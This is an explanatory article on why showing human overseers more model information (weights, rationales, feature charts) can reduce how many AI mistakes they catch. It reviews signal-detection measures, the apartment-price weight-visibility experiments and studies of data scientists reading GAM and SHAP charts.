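# When giving overseers more model information makes them worse at catching mistakes

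## What overseers are shown and how error detection is measured

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when it goes wrong. A radiologist does this when reviewing a program's reading of a scan, and a programmer does it when reading a model's code before using it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, split the work into monitoring and intervention. An overseer is a person who must judge whether an output or action is right and may reject or correct it. The overseer collects evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems.

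Designers often show overseers more than a model's output, adding its weights, a heatmap, a confidence score or a written argument. In experiments, this extra information has not always helped people catch more of the model's mistakes, though designers reasonably expect it to. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people who could see a price model's weights corrected its large errors less than people who could not.

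### The formats

A format, here, is a kind of information that appears beside an output. The main ones, each with an invented example:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The dollars that a price model adds for each bathroom and each square foot |
| Feature chart | Bars for how far income and age moved one applicant's credit score |
| Heatmap | Colour over the part of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis |
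| Confidence score | "87% likely" next to a diagnosis |
| Stated accuracy | A notice that the model was right in nine of its last ten cases |
| Comparison case | The most similar applicant who did get the loan |
| Rationale | A paragraph arguing that a contract clause is void |
| Quoted evidence | An encyclopedia passage next to a claim about a river's length |
| Reasoning trace | A model's working on an algebra problem, written before its answer |
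| Action log | Screenshots and step summaries from an agent that booked a flight |
| Critique | A second model's note that a function fails on an empty list |

Researchers use "transparency" to describe several kinds of model information. In the apartment-price experiments, it means showing people the model's internals. Elsewhere, it can mean telling them how reliable a model is or how it reached a particular output. A result about one kind of transparency may not apply to another. A rationale and a reasoning trace can also look identical on a screen, although a model may write a rationale after it has reached its answer. Either may misrepresent how the model reached that answer.

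### Why more information ought to help

Showing overseers more information about a model could help them catch its mistakes. If they know which inputs drove a prediction, they can compare those inputs with facts the model lacked. If they can see its steps, they can look for the wrong one.

There is also a mathematical case for showing overseers more, based on the work of the statistician David Blackwell. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), an "experiment" is anything that yields an observation whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any pattern of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. An overseer who sees a model's answer and a rationale can follow any rule for accepting and rejecting that she could follow if she saw only the answer, by ignoring the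 rationale. Her best rule with the rationale is therefore at least as good as her best rule without it.

Tamuz (2026) gives the modern form of Blackwell's theorem in *The Value and Cost of Information*. A signal is a "garbling" of another if someone could produce it from the other, perhaps by adding random noise, without learning anything more about the state of the world. Deleting a rationale, for example, produces a garbling. The theorem is that one signal is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

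A short calculation gives the intuition. Let p be the probability that an output is right before the overseer sees a signal, and q the probability afterwards. Let v(q) be the expected payoff from the better of her two options, accepting or rejecting. The payoff from each option is a straight line in q, so v, the higher of two lines, bends upwards. The average of q over all possible signals equals p. It follows that

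E[v(q)] ≥ v(p),

that is, choosing after the signal pays at least as well, on average, as choosing before it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) applies Blackwell's theorem to explanations that a program computes from a case's features and the model's prediction. An ideal reasoner who already has the features and the prediction gains nothing from such an explanation, because they could work out everything in it themselves. Anyone who expects a heatmap or a feature chart to help is therefore assuming that people fall short of ideal reasoning, and the guarantee that extra information does no harm holds only for ideal reasoners. The result does not cover quoted evidence from a document that the overseer could not otherwise see.

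### How it can hurt

Extra information can be harmful only if at least one of the theorem's idealised assumptions fails, because attention is limited, checking takes time or effort, or the person misjudges how useful the information is.

Limited attention is the simplest of these. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) model a well-meaning adviser who chooses what to tell someone when processing information takes effort. If there is only one issue, telling the person everything is always best. With several issues, the adviser can do better by withholding some information so that the person attends to the rest. An overseer usually has several things to look at, including the case itself.

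Checking also takes time. An overseer who has two minutes per case and spends ninety seconds reading a rationale has thirty seconds left for the source document. She has to read some of the rationale to judge whether she can skip the rest.

Misjudging information can do harm even when attending to it takes no effort. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example that applies readily to oversight. Suppose half of a model's outputs are right, and an overseer gains 20 for accepting a right one, loses 30 for accepting a wrong one, and gains or loses nothing for rejecting. She should accept only when the chance that an output is right exceeds 60%, so with no further information she rejects everything and gains nothing. Suppose she then sees a rationale for each output, and eight in nine look good. A good-looking rationale should raise her estimate from 50% to about 56%,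 which is still too low to accept. If she overreacts and raises it to 62.5%, she accepts those outputs and loses nearly 2 on average each time she does.

Underreaction is less harmful, because a person who responds too little to a signal never does worse with it than with no information. But overseers usually face a choice between more and less information, and underreaction can make them do worse with more. In a second example with the same payoffs, Whitmeyer's underreacting decision-maker averages 5 with a coarse signal and about 4.6 with a finer one. The finer signal splits a clear case for acting into a strong case and a weak one, and she fails to act on the weak one.

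Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring. The relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Adding a panel to the screen makes relevant cues more available, but it may make overseers worse at noticing and interpreting them.

### Measuring what overseers catch

In a hypothetical example, a model decides 100 insurance claims, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and an overseer accepts or rejects each decision. She reviews these decisions without the model's rationales and a comparable set with them.

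| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Accuracy of her judgments | 72% | 78% |
| Error detection | 60% | 30% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Response bias, c | −0.21 | −0.90 |

Accuracy is the share of all 100 outputs that she judges correctly, which was 72% (60 + 12) in the first round and 78% (72 + 6) in the second. Error detection is the share of wrong outputs that she rejects or corrects. The rationales raised accuracy by six points but halved error detection, so they would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy.

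Counting this accuracy gain as a success would be odd, since an overseer who accepted everything unread would score 80%. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a model that is right 90% of the time, where blind acceptance would score 90%. The gain also depends on how common errors are. With these acceptance rates, rationales improve accuracy only while fewer than a third of the outputs are wrong. Experimenters often choose that proportion themselves, so it matters whether it resembles the one in real use. Accuracy also treats a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. Here, overseers shown rationales make 12 fewer needless rejections but accept 6 more errors, so the rationales do net harm if a missed error is more than twice as bad as a needless rejection.

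Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates sensitivity from response bias, which the raw counts mix together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes the theory as a framework for overseers. In this framework, each output gives the overseer some impression of how sound it is, and she accepts the output if that impression passes a threshold. Right outputs tend to look sounder than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the ranges are. Response bias is where she sets the threshold, and so how readily she accepts outputs regardless of their quality.

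Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard formulas. Let H be the share of right outputs that she accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that she accepts. Then

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1). A d′ of 0 means that she cannot tell right from wrong at all. A negative c means a lean towards accepting. Without rationales H is 0.75 and F is 0.40, so d′ = 0.67 + 0.25, or about 0.93 before rounding. With them H is 0.90 and F is 0.70, and d′ = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. Some researchers count the rejection of a wrong output as the "hit" instead; d′ comes out the same and c changes sign.

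The formulas also give a rough idea of why she caught fewer errors. If her sensitivity had stayed at 0.93 while she relaxed enough to accept 90% of right outputs, she would have caught about seven wrong ones. She caught six, so most of the fall from twelve comes from a greater readiness to accept, and only about one error from poorer discrimination. The two causes need different remedies. For example, factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, which Stanislaw and Todorov attribute mostly to response bias. Remedies for a changed threshold would fail if the inspectors were instead losing their ability to see the faults.

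The measure d′ is independent of bias only if overseers' impressions of right and wrong outputs both follow normal curves with the same spread, and accept-or-reject data are not enough to check that. When bias changes as much as it does here, a modest change in d′ could be an artefact. Graded ratings ("surely right", "probably right" and so on) allow a measure that depends less on this assumption, the area under the curve that plots H against F for every possible threshold.

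A tendency to accept an AI's advice is not in itself a fault. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), this tendency raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person and can lower it when the person is more accurate.

Response bias can change without a change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, some with AI help that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who got a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present than people working alone (c was lower by 0.19), and those who also got an explanation and uncertainty cues needed less still (lower by 0.34). Participants were saying "yes" to the theme, not to the AI, so the result is evidence of a shifted threshold rather than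 of deference. They were lay people who each completed 20 trials of a word puzzle.

Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires more data than the table holds. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong output that the person would have judged correctly without the AI. Of the 14 wrong decisions the overseer accepted, she might have got nine right on her own. Those nine would be over-reliance, while she would have got the other five wrong anyway. To find out, an experimenter has to collect her answer before she sees the model's, or run a comparison group without the model. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring correct output. The rationales reduced needless rejections from 20 to 8.

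Zhu and colleagues sort answers into four groups, by whether the model was right and whether a rater judged the answer correctly without seeing the justification. Their score is the raters' accuracy with the justification, averaged equally across the four groups, so a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5. In their small human study, 19 undergraduates judged competition mathematics answers with 83.6% accuracy from the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Each person made eight judgments in each setting, so the gap is about four judgments, too few to support a conclusion. The pooled figure also doesn't show whether the extra mistakes came from accepting wrong answers or rejecting correct ones.

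When a model's output is a number, the overseer may have nothing to accept or reject. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead measured how far people's own estimates departed from a badly wrong prediction. They also used "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the model's prediction, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees the model predict $1.2 million and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.25.

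Reported trust is measured with a questionnaire about how reliable or convincing the model seemed, and it can rise without any change in how many errors a person catches. The insurance overseer agreed with the model 86 times with rationales and 68 times without, so she might well say that she trusted it more. Whitmeyer's analysis gives a reason to discount such reports as evidence of benefit, because a person judging by her own beliefs will always find information better than none, even when those beliefs are wrong and the information is costing her money.

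### Scalable oversight

So far the overseer has had some ability of her own to rely on. Scalable oversight studies methods for supervising AI systems whose work people could not reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists several methods, including adversarial protocols and schemes that break a hard judgment into parts small enough for a person to assess. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there was no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production as of October 2026.

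All of these methods show an overseer extra material, whether a critique, a debate transcript or a sub-question with its answer. If her d′ is close to zero when she sees only the output, any ability to tell correct work from incorrect work must come from that material. If the material mainly made her readier to accept, she would approve more of the system's work with no better idea of which parts are wrong.

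## Apartment prices with the model's weights on display

A linear model has about the simplest internals of any model. Each feature has a weight, and an overseer can calculate the prediction herself by multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding the results. If seeing a model's workings helps people catch its mistakes, it should help here. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. They preregistered each experiment, filing their hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

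### The design

Participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City had sold for, with a model's prediction to help them. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, square footage, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers varied whether the model used two of these features (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and whether its weights were visible or hidden.

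Models with different numbers of features would normally make different predictions, which would spoil the comparison. The researchers therefore built the eight-feature model on top of the two-feature one, keeping the same weights for bathrooms and square footage. They picked apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, and showed participants only the rounded price. For all but one apartment, discussed below, everyone with a model saw the same prediction. Differences between the groups must then come from how the model looked.

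Experiment 1 had 1,250 participants, all American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each received a flat $2.50. A group of 252 worked without a model. The rest practised on ten apartments, where they saw the model's prediction, gave their own estimate and then learned the sale price. They then moved on to twelve more apartments without feedback. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the sale price.

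Ten of those twelve apartments were ordinary. The other two, numbers 11 and 12, had odd layouts that led the model to overprice them. They always came last, because people tend to trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

Write m for the model's price, g for a participant's guess at that price, u for her own estimate and a for the actual sale price. The researchers measured three distances:

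- simulation error, |m − g|, which is small if she can predict the model;
- deviation, |m − u|, which is small if she follows the model;
- prediction error, |a − u|, which is small if she gets the price right.

A small deviation from the model's prediction was usually good on the ordinary apartments, since the model was more accurate than the participants, but a large deviation was good on the overpriced ones.

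### Why the model's price was too high

The two-feature model's formula was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Apartment 12 had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. If the apartment had the same floor area but only one bathroom, the model would have priced it at $816,000, which is $700,000 less.

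A weight of $350,000 per bathroom works well enough for ordinary apartments, where a second bathroom presumably tends to come with more bedrooms. It fails when extra bathrooms come without extra bedrooms because, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out, the models don't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. The eight-feature model includes bedrooms but has the same problem, because it is still a sum in which a bathroom adds the same amount whatever else the apartment has. It priced apartment 12 at $1,475,960, which also rounds to $1.5 million.

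The researchers invented apartment 12, so it has no sale price to compare with. Apartment 11 was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000, but it sold for $649,000. A practice apartment with the same size and number of bedrooms, but only one bathroom, sold for $849,000, within $9,000 of the model's price for it.

People who could see the weights could spot the problem by working out from "$350,000 per bathroom" that bathrooms alone accounted for more than a million dollars of a one-bedroom apartment's price. People with a hidden model had to notice that the price looked strange. The researchers expected the visible weights to help, but their registered hypothesis allowed for a difference in either direction, since someone who understands a model better might also follow it more closely.

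### Experiments 1 and 2

These are the averages in Experiment 1 over the ten ordinary apartments:

| Group | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
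| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had predicted, people who saw the two-feature model's weights were best at guessing the prices it predicted (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). The t statistic, like F below, measures the size of a difference against the random variation in the data, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one. People shown eight weights guessed worse than people shown none, perhaps because few people would do eight multiplications for each apartment.

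Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it. In the registered comparison, people deviated from the visible two-feature model about as much as from the hidden eight-feature model (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). Every group would have done better by copying the model. Its displayed prices for these ten apartments were off by about $165,000 on average, going by the published sale prices, while the groups with a model were off by $232,000 or more. Those groups still did much better than people with no model (t(1245) = 15.28, p < 0.001).

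On apartment 12, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The two groups with visible weights gave average estimates of $1.48 million and $1.38 million, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million for the two groups with hidden weights. This is a small effect, with a gap in deviation of about a fifth of a standard deviation, as estimated from the test statistic.

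The results for apartment 11 are harder to interpret. It was the exception to the identical predictions, with the two models pricing it at $1.2 million and $1.1 million after rounding. Deviation did not differ significantly between the four groups (F(3, 994) = 1.03, p = 0.379), but people who saw the weights gave estimates further from the true sale price than people who did not (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). Both results can hold because deviation measures distance from the model's prediction, regardless of direction. Estimates of $1 million and $1.4 million are equally far from a prediction of $1.2 million, but the higher one is $400,000 further from the sale price. Presumably more of the people who saw the weights estimated above the model's prediction.

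For apartment 11, people who had no model came closest to the sale price (t(1245) = −7.99, p < 0.001). So seeing the prediction made people's answers worse, which is over-reliance in the sense used here, and showing the weights increased it.

Experiment 2 was a check on whether New York's prices had confused people who lived elsewhere. The researchers divided all the prices by ten, to match typical American ones, and recruited 750 new participants. This time they registered a direction: people who saw the weights would correct the model less, and more so for the stranger apartment. The results came out much as before:

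- People who saw the weights of the two-feature model again guessed its prices best (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001).
- They again followed it no more closely than others followed the hidden eight-feature model (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.626).
- On apartment 12, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the wrong price (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001), by about a third of a standard deviation.
- On apartment 11, the gap in deviation fell short of significance (t(594) = −1.82, p = 0.069), but estimates were again further from the sale price when the weights were visible (F(1, 594) = 7.16, p = 0.008).

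The result for apartment 12 in Experiment 2 is the strongest evidence in the series, because the researchers had committed to a predicted direction in advance. The findings about price errors on apartment 11 are weaker evidence. The researchers had registered a plan to examine price errors but had not predicted how the groups would differ, and they present these comparisons as post hoc.

Participants also rated their confidence in the model on a five-point scale. In Experiment 1, people who saw the two-feature model's weights averaged a quarter of a point higher than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden (t(994) = 4.27, p < 0.001). This finding was post hoc and did not recur in Experiment 2 (p = 0.303).

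### Experiment 3: estimating before seeing the model

The researchers had expected people to follow the clear, simple model more closely on ordinary apartments, and wondered whether their measure had missed this. A person's final estimate can be close to the model's because she changed her mind or because she already agreed. Weight of advice measures how far she moved from her first guess toward the model's estimate, so it can distinguish the two.

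In Experiment 3, 999 people therefore priced all twelve apartments before hearing about any model. They then went through the apartments again, saw their first estimate and the model's prediction for each one, and gave a final answer. The researchers dropped the step in which people guessed the model's price. They also added a group who saw the hidden model's predictions labeled "Human Expert", but the label made no significant difference.

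The registered comparison again showed no significant difference. Average weight of advice was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). But those models differ in both visibility and number of features. Comparing everyone who saw the weights with everyone who did not gives a clearer difference, with averages of 0.64 in both visible groups and 0.55 and 0.60 in the hidden ones (F(1, 818) = 10.47, p = 0.001). This result appears only in the paper's appendix and was not one of the registered hypotheses, but it makes summaries saying that visible weights do not affect how far people follow a model look too strong.

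Surprisingly, people who saw the weights were not significantly worse than others at correcting the model's mistakes this time, either on apartment 11 (t(798) = −0.96, p = 0.337) or on apartment 12 (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847).

### Experiment 4: a warning about odd apartments

The researchers suspected that the weights had been distracting people from the apartment. In Experiment 3, participants had first studied each apartment on its own, so they might have noticed the strange layouts before any weights appeared. If so, pointing out the strange layouts should also close the gap.

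Experiment 4 had 800 participants and used only the two-feature model. It left out the guessing step and the first estimate. One of the odd apartments was the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment from before. The other was even stranger, with the same rooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1,140,000. Half of the participants saw the model's weights. Half of each group also saw a red message above the odd apartments, saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account.

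| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights visible, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, there was again less correction of the model among people who saw the weights (t(393) = −3.65 for the larger apartment and t(395) = −3.51 for the smaller, both p < 0.001). With the message, the difference was not significant (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101). The message also lowered estimates overall (p < 0.001 for both apartments). The researchers had preregistered all three comparisons without predicting their directions.

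The gap closed for the larger apartment and shrank from $110,000 to $50,000 for the smaller one. A rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that chance could explain the change for the smaller apartment. Finding a significant gap in one pair of groups but not in another does not by itself show that the gaps differ. Estimates were also still poor among people who had read the message. On average, they valued the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.27 million, nearly twice the sale price of apartment 11, which was somewhat larger.

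### Overload or anchoring

The researchers attribute the effect mainly to information overload. They mean visual overload, in which the items on a display compete for attention, rather than strain on working memory. On this account, people reading the weights did not notice that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms.

The main alternative explanation was anchoring. In Experiments 1 and 2, each participant's guess at the model's price stayed on the screen while they made their own estimate. People who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed well, so for apartment 12, which the model overpriced, the number on their screen was much too high. People who couldn't see the weights guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they had a better number to start from.

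Experiment 4 had no guessing step and the gap remained, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole cause. It may not even be a large part, since the gap without the message was a little over a third of a standard deviation, no smaller than in the experiments that included the guess.

The evidence for overload is weaker than the evidence against anchoring. If the amount of information overloaded people, showing eight weights should hurt error correction more than showing two. On apartment 12, the tests for this difference were not significant (p = 0.069 in Experiment 1 and p = 0.129 in Experiment 2). The number of features had no strong effect on error correction in general, which is why the researchers used only the two-feature model in Experiment 4. It did have some effect on apartment 12 in Experiments 2 and 3 (p = 0.045 and p = 0.001), but those tests combine people who saw the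 weights with people who did not, so they provide little evidence about overload.

The researchers also found, in a post hoc analysis, that people who saw all eight weights did worst on the ordinary apartments in Experiments 1 and 2. They were worst at guessing the model's price, strayed furthest from it and made the largest price errors. Information overload could explain this, but so could the simpler possibility that an eight-term formula is hard to use. The differences in price error were also small, at most $16,000 in Experiment 1, or about 1% of the average price.

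The researchers' pilot for Experiment 3 suggests another possible explanation. People gave a first estimate of each apartment's price, then saw the model and its prediction before moving on to the next apartment. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights soon began to make first estimates close to the model's price, before they had seen it (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001). The researchers think these people had learned the weights and were using them. They treated this as a threat to their measurements and redesigned the experiment, but it could also explain the main result. A person who has learned that a bathroom is worth $350,000 will find $1.5 million reasonable for an apartment with three, however carefully she looks at it. She now makes the same mistake as the model, so she is no longer an independent check on it.

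If people borrow the model's rule for their own estimates, that would explain the null result in Experiment 3, where they made their first estimates before they could learn the weights. This explanation also fits Experiment 4, because a message that calls the layout unusual gives people reason to doubt the rule as well as to look at the layout. Showing the weights during practice and removing them for the test could distinguish this explanation from overload. The harm from showing the weights should disappear in the test if overload caused it, but persist if people had borrowed the rule.

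Neither explanation amounts to a general readiness to accept the model's output. In Experiment 1, people who saw the weights followed the model slightly less on ordinary apartments, where it was mostly right (F(1, 994) = 5.83, p = 0.016), and more on apartment 12, where it was badly wrong. This looks more like reduced sensitivity than a shift in response bias. I would not rely on this pattern, though, because the difference on ordinary apartments was not significant in Experiment 2 and went the other way in Experiment 3.

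### How far the result reaches

The participants were lay people using one kind of model, a linear regression, on one task. The evidence about mistakes comes from three odd apartments, all with too many bathrooms. The experiments give no error-detection rate or d′. Nobody recorded what participants looked at or asked them to think aloud, so the cause remains uncertain.

It is also unclear how well a sensible person should have done. According to the blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024), an experimenter who wants to blame poor decisions on bias must first give participants the information that a rational agent would need. Here the practice apartments were misleading. Two of the ten had two bathrooms, and they sold for about $500,000 and $300,000 more than the displayed price. None had three bathrooms. Someone who relied on practice alone might have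 concluded that the model undervalued bathrooms. All the groups with a model saw the same practice apartments, so this can't explain the gap between them, but it does make the high estimates seem more reasonable.

Long series of similar decisions may also make people complacent, as Zhang, Tong and colleagues suggest in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*. Participants in Experiment 1 had already priced twenty apartments before they saw the odd ones. Real overseers often work through long series too, so this may be a realistic feature of the experiment.

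The weights did help the researchers find the model's fault. They saw from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed apartment 12 around that fault. The experiments tested only how well people judge predictions one by one, which is a different task from searching a model for weaknesses before anyone uses it.

### Later tests of visible models

The harm to error correction appeared in three of the four experiments. Each experiment had new participants, but the same team ran all four with the same apartments and much the same screen. Other researchers have since studied the broader question of whether people rely too much on models they can read.

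Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, compared decisions made with a black-box model and with an interpretable one. They controlled for what people believed beforehand and defined over-reliance as relying on the model more than the available information justified. This gave them a benchmark that the apartment experiments lacked. They found that interpretable models can lead to over-reliance, and that the amount varies between models that seem equally interpretable.

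A companion experiment bears on the overload explanation. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman presented one model in two logically equivalent ways, as a set of rules ("yes if A and B, or if C and D") and as a score function, which adds up points for each feature. People relied more on the score function and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score function seem more complex by replacing its whole-number points with fractional ones, people behaved much as they did with the rules.

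People relied more on the tidy version than on the one with messier numbers, perhaps because they felt they understood it. If clutter were the main danger, the messier numbers should have made things worse. The two-feature apartment model also had round numbers and a short formula, so a feeling of understanding may have contributed there too.

Related results exist for formats other than weights. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanation styles by measuring how people's decisions changed from those they made unaided. It reports that styles that included examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret but were associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

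In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions, with pay that depended on their answers. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. If those effects held steady, explanations would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 52% of the time, but they would also make people worse at catching every kind of mistake it made. Unlike the mixed pattern in the apartment experiments, this pattern is what we would see if explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice.

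Expertise does not seem to be reliable protection. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) found that 119 machine-learning practitioners were 17% less accurate about a model and its data when they had interpretability tools.

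## Data scientists looking for faults in feature charts

The people who priced apartments were not machine-learning professionals, so they lacked training that might have helped them catch the model's mistakes. Data scientists know how training data can be flawed. They also often have to decide whether a whole model is fit to use, not just whether one output is right.

A model can get nearly every test case right and still be unfit for use, for example if it identifies fractures by recognising which scanner took the image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that test scores often miss such shortcuts because the test data tend to contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. Checking outputs one by one would miss them too, so seeing inside the model should help here if it helps anywhere.

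### What a feature chart shows

A feature chart shows how much each input contributed to a prediction. The easiest charts to understand come from generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature:

score = b + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + …

The apartment model was a special case of a GAM in which every curve was a straight line. A GAM's curves can also bend or jump, and a person can inspect the whole model by looking at them one at a time.

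Most models can't be split into one curve per feature. If the effect of age depends on education, for example, no single curve describes it. SHAP, a method and a free software package, still gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction, using Shapley values from game theory. It averages how much each feature changes the prediction over every order in which the features could become known.

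Suppose a model gives an average person a 20% chance of earning over $50,000. Knowing only that she has a degree raises this to 35%, knowing only her age raises it to 30%, and knowing both raises it to 55%. The degree raises the chance by 15 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 20 points. Age adds 10 or 20, so its share is 15. The two shares add up to the 35 points between 20% and 55%.

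A local chart shows each feature's share of one prediction, which suits a person judging a single output. A global chart ranks the features by importance over many predictions, and a dependence plot shows how one feature's share changes with its value. Both suit a person judging the whole model.

The shares depend on choices the chart doesn't show. To calculate a prediction "knowing only her age", the method has to fill in her other features, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions that do this differently. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that the way a data scientist encodes age or race can also change the results. Even a faithful chart only describes the model, so the reader still has to decide whether the model makes sense.

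### Six problems in a table of incomes

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems they often ran into at work. The researchers then built those problems into a task for eleven data scientists. The task used a model that predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned over $50,000. Six participants had GAM charts and five had SHAP charts. All had a tutorial and a notebook for running their own analyses.

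Participants answered ten questions, six of which pointed towards the problems. For example, one asked about the relationship between age and income. The researchers counted a problem as found if the answer mentioned any confusion, suspicion or need for more testing.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
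| Duplicate categories | Listed federal employees under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four crude bands | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model from 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

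Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems. The last two rows raise that average, because people can suspect without a chart that a model from 1994 is out of date, or that 20 cases are too few to learn much from. Of the four faults planted in the data, participants found an average of one (11 of a possible 44 finds).

The false ages produced a spike at 38 in the charts, though there is no natural reason for 38 to differ so much from 37 or 39. One participant noticed it and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared the chart with the data, saw that they agreed, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the chart and the data were bound to agree, because the chart accurately showed a spike that the model had learned from the same faulty data.

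Some participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. On seven-point scales, participants' average confidence was 5.6 that they understood the charts and 5.0 that the explanations were reasonable. Two people made little use of the tools, which they felt explained too little.

Eleven interviews can show that trained people make a certain kind of mistake and what they are thinking when they make it, but they are a poor guide to how common the mistake is. All eleven people came from one company, and even in a random sample, a result of 4 out of 11 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 69%.

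Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These charts lowered people's confidence in the model (F(1, 101) = 25.05, p < 0.001), so they were paying some attention to the content. But the rearranged charts did not significantly change how ready people thought the model was for deployment, or how many voiced suspicions. Across all the groups, about two thirds leaned towards deploying it.

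In their survey answers, some participants also seem to have made up explanations to fit the chart. One with a scrambled chart reasoned that a married, college-educated, full-time worker would have a high income, which "makes actual sense". Another, with a normal chart, decided that widowed people earn more because they inherit. No more than 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis meant on any of the charts, and around half did not understand it at all.

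Experience helped a little. More experienced people read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. But the correlation between experience and confidence in the model was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. One person with four years' experience saw no red flags in a scrambled chart, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

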